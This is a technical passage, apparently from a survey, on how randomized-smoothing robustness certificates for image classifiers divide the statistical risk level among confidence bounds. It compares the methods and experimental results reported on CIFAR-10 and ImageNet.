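However, this does not lead to a false certificate. The other nine classes receive no votes, but the upper bound for a class with no votes is still 1 − √0.025, or about 0.842. This is far above 0.158, so the procedure always abstains.

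Suppose there are 10,000 votes, ten equally likely classes and α = 0.001. A class then needs about 1,100 votes, instead of the expected 1,000, for its lower bound to exceed its true probability of 0.1. Some class gets that many in about 0.5% of samples, ten times the permitted 0.05%. But a leader with 1,100 votes doesn't get a positive radius, because its lower bound is barely above 0.1, while the other nine classes share about 8,900 votes, so at least one of them has 989 or more and an upper bound of at least 0.109. For a positive radius, the leader would need about 1,190 votes even if the rest split evenly, and the chance of this is below one in ten million.

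A false certificate is most likely with two classes. If each has a probability of one half, either can get a lower bound above one half by chance, and the upper bound on the other is then below one half. Each of these two errors has a probability of at most α/2, so the probability that either happens is at most α. With three equally likely classes, the chance of a positive radius is below 0.00002.

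A certificate needs a guarantee for all class probabilities, not only equal ones. If the votes pick the true top class, t, the two bounds that matter are the lower bound on t and the upper bound on the true runner-up. Both classes are fixed, so the earlier argument limits the risk to α. But a wrong class could also lead by enough to get a certificate. The chance of this seems small, but the two bounds have already used all of α.

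A slightly different split closes the gap:

1. Draw one sample, and call the two classes with the most votes A and b.
2. Apply the test of Hung and Fithian to A's lead over b, at risk level α/3. Abstain if A does not pass.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_b, each at level α/3, and put them into the top-two formula.

The test confirms a wrong class with probability at most α/3. The lower bound on t and the upper bound on the true runner-up each fail with probability at most α/3. If none of these errors occurs, A is t, and b has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so the radius is valid. The total risk is at most α and still does not depend on c. Only the top class needs a test, which can usually confirm it easily.

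This version helps most when the top two classes have similar probabilities, because a small pilot sample then often picks the wrong class. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, choosing from 10,000 votes instead of 100 pilot votes practically always gives the right class. With the risk split into thirds, the procedure abstains in about 4% of samples, because the lead is occasionally too small. Using thirds instead of halves reduces the radius only slightly, from 0.022σ to 0.021σ when the vote shares match the probabilities.

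### Why grouping cannot do better

The class partitioning method (CPM) divides α by the number of groups, c*. With the same top class and estimation votes, the two-bound certificate's radius is never smaller than CPM's.

With three or more classes, CPM always has at least three groups, so it computes the lower bound L at risk level α/3 or less. The two-bound certificate computes L at α/2, and this higher risk level gives a higher L.

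For the upper bound, let b again be the rival with the most votes. CPM puts b in some group, alone or with other classes, so that group has at least as many votes as b. CPM also computes the group's upper bound at a lower risk level, which raises it further. CPM's largest upper bound is therefore above U_b, whatever the pilot sample or grouping rule. Dividing α by c also gives a looser bound, because c is at least three.

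The vote counts from the worked example of CPM confirm this. There, 4,600 of 10,000 votes went to A and 2,000 to the strongest rival. At a risk level of 0.0005 each, the bounds are 0.4436 and 0.2134, and the radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.4436) − Φ⁻¹(0.2134)) = 0.326σ.

CPM gave a radius of 0.323σ with a good grouping, but only about 0.30σ on average over pilot samples. The two-bound certificate uses the pilot sample only to find A. With A at 46% and the runner-up at 20%, 100 pilot votes are nearly always enough to find it.

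The table adds the two-bound radius to the earlier comparisons. All radii are in multiples of σ and are calculated for 1,000 classes, α = 0.001 and 10,000 estimation votes split in proportion to the class probabilities. The CPM radii are for a good pilot sample in the first four rows and a typical one in the last two.

| Vote split | One-versus-rest | α/1,000 for each class | CPM | Two bounds at α/2 |
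|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes for A | 3.20 | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.17 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.214 | 0.193 | 0.210 | 0.212 |
| 46%, 20%, 12%, 8%, and 14% for many others | abstains | 0.307 | 0.323 | 0.326 |
| 45%, 40%, and 15% for many others | abstains | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| 40%, and ten rivals with 6% each | abstains | 0.574 | 0.280 | 0.597 |
| 30%, and 70 rivals with 1% each | abstains | 0.78 | usually abstains | 0.82 |

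The largest gains over CPM are in the last two rows, where many rivals have similar probabilities and CPM merges too many of them. The two-bound certificate never merges rivals, so it doesn't rely on a pilot sample to decide which ones to merge.

The number of similar rival classes still has some effect on the radius, because the certificate has to use the highest vote count among them. Among 70 rivals with an expected 100 votes each, the highest count is typically about 124 by chance, which reduces the radius in the last row from 0.82σ to about 0.78σ. When α is divided by 1,000, the same high count reduces the radius to about 0.75σ.

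Only the one-versus-rest certificate can still have a larger radius, since it uses all of α for a single bound. Its advantage is largest when the vote is unanimous, at about 1% of the radius. Voráček describes the loss from sharing the risk between two estimates as usually insignificant, and the table supports this.

The procedure of Däubener and colleagues also gives 0.326σ in the third row, but only when its ranking test confirms the runner-up. Choosing the runner-up again from the estimation votes gives the same radius without the test, and removes the unaccounted-for risk of the test identifying the wrong class.

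### Top-k predictions

For top-k predictions, the SimuEM procedure of Jia and colleagues bounds all c classes at level α/c, but the radius depends only on the lower bound for the label l and the k largest upper bounds among the other classes. The argument for two bounds extends to this case, with α divided by k + 1 instead of c.

Suppose we fix the label l without looking at the estimation votes, as Jia and colleagues do, and compute every bound at level α/(k + 1). Let q_1 ≥ q_2 ≥ ... ≥ q_k be the true probabilities of the k most likely rivals. The lower bound on p_l and the upper bounds on these k rivals are k + 1 statements about fixed classes, so they all hold with probability at least 1 − α.

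Now sort the upper bounds of all the rivals from largest to smallest, and call them u_1, u_2 and so on. Take any j from 1 to k. Each of the j most likely rivals has a probability of at least q_j, and when the k + 1 statements hold, its upper bound is at least as large. At least j rivals therefore have upper bounds of q_j or more, which means that

u_j ≥ q_j for every j from 1 to k.

The radius is valid whether or not the rivals with the largest bounds are the most likely ones. The sums s_t in the radius equation are at least as large as they would be with the true probabilities, and larger sums give a smaller radius. A lower bound on p_l that is below the true value also gives a smaller radius. The computed radius is therefore no larger than the one from the exact probabilities, which the theorem of Jia and colleagues guarantees. Capping the sums at 1 minus the lower bound on p_l is safe,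 as before.

For an example, take the worked vote counts again, and certify that the class with 2,000 votes stays among the top three. Its strongest rivals have 4,600, 1,200 and 800 votes. The label drops out only if all three overtake it, and here the one with 800 votes determines the radius. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, the two ways of dividing the risk give these results:

| Risk level of each bound | Lower bound on the label | Upper bound on the third rival | Radius |
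|---|---|---|---|
| α/1,000 | 0.181 | 0.094 | 0.204σ |
| α/4 | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.225σ |

If the probabilities were known exactly, the radius would be 0.282σ, so the smaller divisor recovers about a quarter of the radius lost to sampling and the full correction. For top-five predictions on ImageNet, six bounds replace 1,000. The reduction is smaller on CIFAR-10, where k = 3 requires four bounds instead of ten. At k = 9 there is no reduction, because k + 1 equals the number of classes.

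## Tighter intervals, uneven splits and adaptive sampling

Besides bounding fewer quantities, one can recover certified radius by dividing α unevenly between the bounds, computing tighter bounds from the same votes, or deciding during sampling how many votes to draw. These three methods work with or without a correction over classes.

### Giving one bound more of the risk

A top-two certificate with two bounds can give the lower bound on p_A a share λ of α, and the upper bound on p_B the rest. By the normal approximation and the slope of Φ⁻¹, a bound on a probability p reduces the radius by about

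(σ/2) × z × w(p)/√n, with w(p) = √(p(1 − p))/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where z is the bell-curve point at that bound's risk level. The weight w(p) is 1.25 at p = 0.5, 1.43 at 0.2 and 0.8, and 3.7 at 0.01 and 0.99. It grows with the distance from one half, and p_B is never closer to one half than p_A, because p_B is at most p_A and at most 1 − p_A. The bound on the runner-up therefore has at least as much weight as the bound on the top class.

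For an unconfident input, the best split gives each bound a share of α roughly in proportion to its weight. If p_A is 0.3 and p_B is 0.01, the runner-up's bound should get about three quarters of α. With 10,000 votes, this adds only about 0.001σ to the radius of 0.82σ that an even split gives, because each bound depends on the logarithm of its share.

For a confident input, the bound on the top class matters more, because the lower bound L on p_A also caps p_B at 1 − L. If all 10,000 votes go to A and its share λ of α is above one half, this cap is tighter than the separate bound on p_B, so the radius depends on L alone. At α = 0.001, the radius is 3.171σ with an even split, 3.194σ when A gets 90% of α, and 3.199σ when A gets all of it, which is the one-versus-rest certificate. In the unconfident example, giving A 90% of α would reduce the radius by about 0.006σ.

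A program may choose λ from the pilot sample, but not from the estimation votes. Voráček tried different splits on CIFAR-10 and found no significant effect, as one would expect from such small differences.

An uneven split helps more when the certificate bounds 1,000 classes separately. An equal split gives the bound on A one thousandth of α, although it is one of only two bounds that affect the radius. In the earlier example with probabilities of 46% and 20%, the best split gives A about 57% of α and divides the rest among the other 999 classes. This raises the radius from 0.307σ to about 0.315σ, still less than the 0.326σ from two bounds at α/2.

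### Randomized Clopper-Pearson bounds

Ordinary Clopper-Pearson bounds are conservative because vote counts are whole numbers. With n votes there are only n + 1 possible lower bounds, and Voráček points out that the chance of a false bound can therefore equal α for at most n + 1 true probabilities. The largest possible lower bound is α^(1/n), so the chance of a false bound is zero for any true probability above this value, which is 0.933 with 100 votes and α = 0.001.

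Voráček removes the slack by adding a random number. Suppose a class gets k of n votes. Draw W uniformly between 0 and 1, and take as the lower bound the smallest p above which

P(X > k) + W × P(X = k) > α, where X ~ Binomial(n, p).

Setting W = 1 gives the ordinary bound. As W falls towards 0, the bound rises towards the ordinary bound for k + 1 votes. Voráček proves that this bound is false with probability exactly α, whatever the true probability, and that no other valid method rules out too-low values more often.

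Suppose the true probability is 0.5 in the example with two votes and α = 0.05. The ordinary bound is then never false, but the randomized bound exceeds 0.5 when both votes go to the class and W is below 0.2. This happens with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which equals the permitted error rate α.

Randomization moves the bound by no more than one extra vote would. When 80% of 10,000 votes go to A, an extra vote changes the one-versus-rest radius by less than 0.0004σ. The effect is larger near unanimity, where the bound is within a few votes of 1 and Φ⁻¹ is steepest. If all n votes go to A, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). With 10,000 votes and W = 0.5, the radius rises from 3.20σ to 3.23σ. Voráček attributes the sharp drop at the end of published certified-accuracy curves to the limit α^(1/n), which the randomized bound can exceed.

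If the vote is unanimous and W is α or less, no p satisfies the inequality. A program can then use the ordinary bound, which is still valid, instead of 1, which would give an infinite radius. The program must also draw W only once, since redrawing it until the radius looks good would raise the risk above α.

A correction over classes changes only the risk level in the inequality, to α/c or α/2. With 1,000 classes and 10,000 unanimous votes, the full correction reduces the certified radius by 0.21σ, and randomization with W = 0.5 recovers about 0.015σ of that. The two-bound argument requires that a rival with more votes never has a lower upper bound. Drawing a separate W for each class could violate this requirement when two rivals tie, but using the same W for every class preserves it. Sharing W is allowed because the union bound does not require independent errors.

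### Dividing the risk over sampling stages

Many inputs do not need 100,000 votes if the question is only whether the prediction is certifiable at a given radius r. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, therefore sample in stages. Their main subject is using several networks together as the base classifier, which makes every vote more expensive. After a pilot sample has picked the top class, each of s stages works as follows:

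1. Draw a fresh sample, larger than the one before.
2. Compute a lower bound on p_A at risk level α/s. If it is high enough for radius r, certify and stop.
3. Compute an upper bound on p_A. If it is too low for radius r, abstain and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next stage, or abstain after the last one.

With α divided by s, the last stage needs n(1 + log(s)/log(1/α)) votes to reach the same maximum radius as n votes at the full α. This is the earlier formula for unanimous votes, with stages in place of classes. With four stages, the last stage needs about 20% more votes. Horváth and colleagues use stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 votes.

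On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the first stage decided 75% of the images for a model trained with Gaussian noise, and only 3% reached the last stage. The average was about 4,900 votes per image, a twentieth of the usual number, and about four fifths of all votes went to the 3% that reached the last stage. At r = 0.75, 10% of images reached the last stage, and the reduction in votes fell to a factor of six.

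### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true value. Sampling can therefore stop once the answer is clear, or continue past any planned number of votes. Voráček constructs such sequences in two ways.

The first uses the union bound, but not an even division. It computes a new interval after 2, 4, 8 and so on votes, and the kth interval gets a risk of α/(k(k + 1)). These risks add up to α however long the sampling lasts. Between two checks the last interval remains in force. The width is of order

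√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t)

after t votes, so the price of unlimited checking grows extremely slowly. Unlike the stages of Horváth and colleagues, each check uses all the votes so far.

The second construction uses a bet against each candidate value p of p_A. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each vote, estimates p_A as q = (H + 1/2)/(t + 1), where H of the t votes so far went to A. A vote for A multiplies the wealth by q/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is the true probability, the game is fair, so by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. The sequence drops p once the wealth reaches 1/α.

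For example, at α = 0.001, ruling out every p_A up to one half takes 13 unanimous votes, compared with ten if the sample size is fixed in advance.

Voráček compared both sequences with the staged procedure on CIFAR-10, using σ = 1 and the one-versus-rest certificate. The table gives the average number of votes needed to decide whether an image was certifiable at the target radius, for one model and a retrained copy.

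| Target radius and model | Stages | Betting sequence | Union-bound sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, first model | 1,976 | 531 | 635 |
| 0.5, retrained | 4,150 | 2,206 | 2,665 |
| 1.25, first model | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,557 |
| 1.25, retrained | 2,266 | 1,665 | 1,674 |
| 2, first model | 4,623 | 2,130 | 2,670 |
| 2, retrained | 4,760 | 3,932 | 3,717 |

The sequences needed fewer votes every time, but the reduction depends heavily on the model. At radius 0.5, the betting sequence cut the number of votes by a factor of 3.7 for the first model and 1.9 for the retrained one. In another test, which ran until a two-sided interval was narrower than 0.01, the union-bound sequence took 197,628 votes on average and the staged procedure took 768,560.

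To correct over classes, one runs a separate confidence sequence for each class at level α/c. Each sequence already covers every sample size, so repeated checking needs no further correction. With 1,000 classes and four stages, the staged procedure would leave only α/4,000 for each bound. In the betting version, the wealth needed to rule out a value rises from 1/α to c/α. For 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, c/α is one million, and ruling out p_A up to one half takes 24 unanimous votes instead of 13. The two-bound certificate requires a wealth of only 2/α.

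### When the base classifier outputs probabilities

Before choosing a class, most classifiers give each class a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. Smoothing can average these scores instead of counting votes. Lecuyer and colleagues certify such averages in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), and their certificate requires the top label's lower bound to exceed every other label's upper bound. The top-two formula also holds for average scores, but Clopper-Pearson bounds do not, because a sum of fractional scores does not follow a binomial distribution.

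Hoeffding's inequality applies to any numbers between 0 and 1, but ignores how much they vary. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use the empirical Bernstein inequality instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the observed average by at most

√(2S log(2/δ)/n) + 7 log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the sample variance. The same margin works in the other direction. With 10,000 noisy copies and δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's margin is 0.0186. The Bernstein margin is 0.0057 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.021 if it is 0.5, the largest possible. The two are equal at about 0.43.

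For a given mean, votes of 0 or 1 have the largest variance possible for values between 0 and 1. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* gives an example in which a score stays close to one half. Turning the score into a vote raises its variance to one quarter, however little it varied before.

A score with low variance can still give a small radius. If A's score is 0.6 on every noisy copy, the Bernstein bound on its average is 0.598 and the one-versus-rest radius is 0.25σ. Counting votes instead gives a radius of 3.20σ, because A wins on every copy. The paper therefore tries three ways of turning the network's raw outputs into scores, at 50 settings from nearly even scores to nearly pure votes, and uses a pilot sample to choose the best combination for each input. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier chosen for that input and does not cover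 the case where a perturbed input leads to a different choice.

The paper's definition requires the intervals for all c classes to hold simultaneously, yet its algorithm computes each one at the full α. If the top class is chosen using separate samples, the total risk is at most 2α by the two-bound argument, and using α/2 for each bound would reduce it to α. Here the certificate must use the largest upper bound among all rival classes, because a rival with a lower average but higher variance can have a higher upper bound.

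Delattre and colleagues (2025) combine the Bernstein inequality with the standard α/c. With α = 0.001 and 1,000 classes, the correction raises log(2/δ) from 7.6 to 14.5. This makes the variance term of the margin 1.4 times as large and the other term 1.9 times as large, so the correction widens the interval most, in relative terms, when the variance is low. Their class partitioning method would work with the Bernstein inequality too, because the scores of a group also sum to between 0 and 1.

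Liang proposes a way to avoid dividing α by the number of classes. For each noisy copy, the method subtracts the largest rival score from A's score, then puts a single lower bound on the mean of these differences. The largest rival score averages at least as much as any one rival's score, so the mean difference never exceeds p_A − p_B. It can be far lower when different rivals lead on different copies. If each copy only votes for one class, the difference is 1 or −1 and its mean is 2p_A − 1, the same as if all the rivals were merged into one class.

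That argument works for certificates based on p_A − p_B, but the top-two formula contains Φ⁻¹. For this case Liang applies a polynomial approximation of Φ⁻¹ to each score before averaging, whereas the formula applies Φ⁻¹ to the averages. The paper proves that the polynomial is conservative, but not that applying it before averaging is. Suppose A has a score of almost 1 on 60% of the copies and a single rival has a score of almost 1 on the rest. With a polynomial of degree three and unlimited sampling, the method gives a radius of 0.32σ, which is larger than the 0.25σ that these probabilities can guarantee.

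## What the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments show

The radius a real classifier loses when α is divided among the classes depends on how its votes are spread over them, which varies by image. Several papers have compared certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly with ResNet-110 and ResNet-50. A few comparisons vary only the risk level. The others also change the radius formula, which for most images affects the radius far more than the risk level does.

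### Varying only the risk level

Cohen and colleagues plotted certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images for several values of α, with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes per image, and the curves differed little. They used the one-versus-rest formula throughout, so only the confidence bound changed with α.

By a rough calculation, correcting for 1,000 classes barely changes certified accuracy on ImageNet at radii up to 0.5. With 100,000 votes and σ = 0.25, the correction shortens a one-versus-rest radius in that range by about 0.002 to 0.004. Certified accuracy falls from 67% at radius 0 to 49% at radius 0.5, or about 36 percentage points per unit of radius, so a shift of 0.004 lowers it by about 0.15 points, less than one image in 500. The change would be easy to see only at the far end of the curve, where the largest possible radius drops from 0.95 to 0.91.

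Jia and colleagues ran a similar test with SimuEM, which bounds every class at α/c. They certified top-3 predictions on both datasets, using the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes. The curves for different confidence levels almost overlap, which Jia and colleagues explain by noting that the interval width changes only slowly with the confidence level.

Comparing results at different values of α also shows the effect of the correction, because dividing α by ten has the same effect on each bound as choosing an α ten times smaller. On CIFAR-10, SimuEM at α = 0.01 gives each of the ten bounds a risk of 0.001, which is what each would get at α = 0.001 without the correction. The gap between the curves for 0.01 and 0.001 is therefore exactly the loss from correcting for ten classes at α = 0.001. The same comparison isn't possible on ImageNet, because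 its 1,000 classes would require curves for α = 1 and α = 0.001, and a certificate at α = 1 has no confidence.

Voráček tried different splits of α on CIFAR-10, again with no significant effect. This is a third test of this kind because the top-two formula stays the same. Voráček calls the role of α "absolutely negligible" for perturbations measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes instead of Euclidean length.

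Cohen and colleagues and Jia and colleagues used 100,000 votes in their tests. The correction reduces the certified radius less when there are more votes, so these results are weaker evidence of its effect in studies that draw 10,000 votes or fewer.

### One-versus-rest against separate bounds

Jia and colleagues also compared SimuEM with BinoCP, their name for the one-versus-rest method, again for top-3 predictions at σ = 0.5. SimuEM certified more images at small radii, and BinoCP certified more at large ones. They explain that an image with a large radius has a large lower bound on its label's probability, so 1 minus that bound is already a good upper bound for every rival. Computing separate bounds then helps little, while the correction still loosens them.

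The difference between BinoCP and SimuEM can be calculated exactly at the largest certifiable radii. If all 100,000 votes go to the label, the top-3 radius is 2.24 with BinoCP, while with SimuEM it is 2.21 on CIFAR-10 and 2.16 on ImageNet. Only BinoCP can therefore certify an ImageNet image at radii between 2.16 and 2.24. Jia and colleagues give no figures for the differences between the curves. For scale, SimuEM certified that the true label stays in the top three at radius 0.5 for 67.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 57.8% of ImageNet images.

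The same pattern appears outside image classification. Bojchevski and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate on Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 research papers linked by citations, in which the classifier predicts each paper's topic. The attacker adds or deletes words in a paper's description, and the radius is the number of these changes. With a million votes per paper and α = 0.01, the separate bounds at α/C certified more papers at most of the smaller radii, while the one-versus-rest certificate certified more at the larger ones. Averaged over all radii, the share of papers certified was 1.2 percentage points higher with the separate bounds.

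The difference is much larger than that average at a few of the largest radii, where the one-versus-rest certificate certified about 15 percentage points more papers. This is probably because these radii are whole numbers. When many papers have a nearly unanimous vote, a slightly lower bound on the top class can reduce all their radii from the same whole number to the next one down. With Gaussian noise the radius is continuous, and the same reduction in the bound would shorten each radius by a few per cent.

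Bojchevski and colleagues also certified a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, with every pixel reduced to black or white. They drew 100,000 votes over the ten classes. They report that separate bounds tended to give better guarantees here too, and they used separate bounds by default in their other experiments.

Only Voráček's comparison, among these, reports an average radius. It covers 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1 and α = 0.001, apparently with the standard 100,000 votes. The average certified radius was 0.50 with the one-versus-rest certificate and 0.61 with the two-bound certificate, an increase of 22%.

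Nearly all of this increase must come from the formula. Splitting α between two bounds shortens an image's radius by at most about 0.024 at this noise level, and by that much only when the vote is unanimous. Voráček did not compute the average for α/10, but it can be estimated. Going from α/2 to α/10 shortens the radius of a unanimous image by about 0.05, and other images lose less. The average with the full correction would therefore have been at least 0.56, and probably close to 0.61, because an average of 0.61 is far below the 3.79 of a unanimous image. So on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, separate bounds are worth using even if α is divided by the number of classes.

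This result depends heavily on the noise level. At σ = 1, many CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise and the votes scatter across classes, which makes the one-versus-rest certificate weakest. Other comparisons on CIFAR-10 found much smaller differences. Däubener and colleagues saw only minor improvements from bounding a confirmed runner-up, and Khilji and colleagues' merged, separate and combined versions were within one percentage point of each other.

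### The class partitioning study

Of these experiments, only the one by Delattre and colleagues includes CPM, their class partitioning method. They certified 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-110 at noise levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They trained the networks on noisy images, following Cohen and colleagues. Each image got 100 pilot votes and 10,000 estimation votes, with α = 0.001. For every dataset and noise level, they plotted certified accuracy against radius for one-versus-rest at the full α, separate bounds at α/c, and CPM.

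At high noise, the votes spread over several classes, and separate bounds at α/c did better than one-versus-rest. CPM did about as well as the separate bounds. At low noise, most votes go to one class, and one-versus-rest did better than the separate bounds, with CPM closely following it. At intermediate noise levels, CPM did better than both. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of classes, which makes α/c more conservative.

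These results appear as curves and verbal descriptions, with no table of values, so the size of the gains has to be estimated. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 with 10,000 votes, dividing α among CPM's usual three to five groups instead of 1,000 classes increases a typical radius by 0.01 to 0.02, if the pilot sample groups the classes well. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments at this noise level, certified accuracy falls from 57% at radius 0 to 37% at radius 1, or 20 points per unit of radius. The expected gain over most of the curve is therefore 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two images out of 500.

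The gain should be much easier to see at the end of the curve. The next table gives the largest radius each procedure can return with 10,000 votes, calculated for a unanimous vote and three groups in CPM.

| Dataset and noise level | One-versus-rest | α/c | CPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.384 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3.16 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
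| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 3.20 | 2.99 | 3.16 |

On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, using α/c cannot certify any image beyond radius 1.50, while CPM can certify images up to 1.58. Relative to σ, the gap on CIFAR-10 is less than half as large, which is consistent with the larger gain observed on ImageNet.

In the main text, Delattre and colleagues say that the α/c intervals perform strongly "at high perturbation levels" and that one-versus-rest provides robustness at lower ones. If "perturbation levels" refers to the radius, this conflicts with the table, where α/c certifies nothing at the largest radii. It also conflicts with the results of Jia and colleagues and Bojchevski and colleagues, who both found the opposite order. The paper's appendix compares the methods by noise level instead, which agrees with the calculations.

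Small gaps between the curves are also hard to interpret because Delattre and colleagues report no repeated runs. CPM depends on a random pilot sample of just 100 votes, so a second run could group the classes of the same image differently. Certified radii are usually far smaller than the perturbations needed for known attacks to succeed, and Delattre and colleagues write that tighter intervals do not fully explain this difference. In the rest of the paper, they look for the explanation in the smoothness of the network.

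### Two changes at once

Switching from one-versus-rest to α/c replaces 1 − p_A with a separate bound on the runner-up, which can only help, but it also lowers the risk level of each bound, which can only hurt. The curves show the net effect.

The table shows how much the mixture can differ between two images. The first image gets 60% of its votes for A and 10% for the strongest rival, while the second gets all its votes for A. Radii are in multiples of σ, for 10,000 votes, 1,000 classes and α = 0.001.

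| Formula and risk level of each bound | 60% and 10% | 100% and 0% |
|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest, α | 0.214 | 3.20 |
| One-versus-rest, α/1,000 | 0.193 | 2.99 |
| Top-two, α/2 | 0.718 | 3.17 |
| Top-two, α/1,000 | 0.697 | 2.99 |

For the first image, changing the formula more than triples the radius, while changing the risk level moves it by about 0.02σ under either formula. For the second image, the formula makes no difference and the whole loss comes from the risk level. Jia et al., Bojchevski et al. and Delattre et al. all compared the first row with the last. When α/c does better in their experiments, the gain comes from the formula, despite the correction. When it does worse, the correction causes the loss, but the comparison doesn't show whether the top-two formula needed such a severe correction.

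Voráček compared the first row with the third, which is a fairer test of the formula because the risk level hardly changes. But this comparison has no curve for α/c, so it does not show how much dividing α by c would have weakened the certificates.

In the study by Delattre and colleagues, the α/c and CPM curves use the same top-two formula, so the gap between them is the closest thing to a measurement of the divisor's effect on ImageNet. But merging can also loosen CPM's largest upper bound, and the two procedures may pick different top classes, since α/c chooses from the estimation sample and CPM from the 100 pilot votes. At high noise, where the leading classes are often close, CPM can pick the wrong class and lose a certificate that α/c would have kept. The gap therefore probably understates the gain from a smaller divisor alone.

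The study does not compare CPM with a baseline that uses two bounds at α/2, a method Delattre and colleagues consider invalid. With the same top class and estimation votes, the baseline's curve could never fall below CPM's, and the gap would have shown how much CPM loses on real images when its pilot sample groups the classes badly. That loss could be negligible at low noise, where three groups are usually enough, and larger at σ = 1.

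None of these experiments plots results for α/2 and α/c together, so no one has directly measured the effect of the disagreement between Voráček and Delattre et al. on either dataset.

### A test that varies only the divisor

Such a measurement would be easy to make, because all the certificates can use the same vote counts. Cohen and colleagues already did something similar when they projected their results to other sample sizes by keeping each image's vote shares fixed. A test of the divisor could run as follows:

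1. For each test image, draw a pilot sample and 100,000 estimation votes, and store the count for every class.
2. Take the top class from the pilot sample, and keep it for every version of the certificate.
3. Compute the lower bound on the top class and the upper bound on the most-voted rival at risk level α/m, for m = 2, 3, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000.
4. Put each pair of bounds into the top-two formula, and record the change in radius for each image.
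5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with only the first 1,000 and the first 10,000 estimation votes.

On CIFAR-10, the largest m would be 10. Adding one-versus-rest at α and at α/c would fill in the other rows of the table above for every image and separate the effect of the formula from that of the risk level. CPM could use the same counts. Its result should be averaged over many pilot samples, with the top class held fixed, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a lucky grouping or a wrong top class.

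Collecting the votes would take about 15 hours for 500 ImageNet images and about two hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images, at the speeds Cohen and colleagues report for a single graphics processor. Computing the bounds for all the divisors afterwards would take almost no time.

A smaller divisor gives a larger radius for any fixed set of votes, so the direction of the result is known beforehand. The test would measure how large the difference is and on what kind of image it occurs. An average over all images could hide this, so reporting the change separately for images with different values of p_A, and counting the lost certificates, would be more informative.

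Experiments on real images cannot show whether α/2 is valid, because the exact class probabilities are unknown. A simulation can check particular cases by fixing the probabilities, drawing a million sets of vote counts from them, and counting how often the computed radius exceeds the exact one. If α/2 is valid, this should happen at most about 1,000 times at α = 0.001, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a true error rate of 0.0012 would be easy to detect. The most useful cases would have several rivals with equal or nearly equal probabilities, because the rival with the most votes is then often not the true runner-up.
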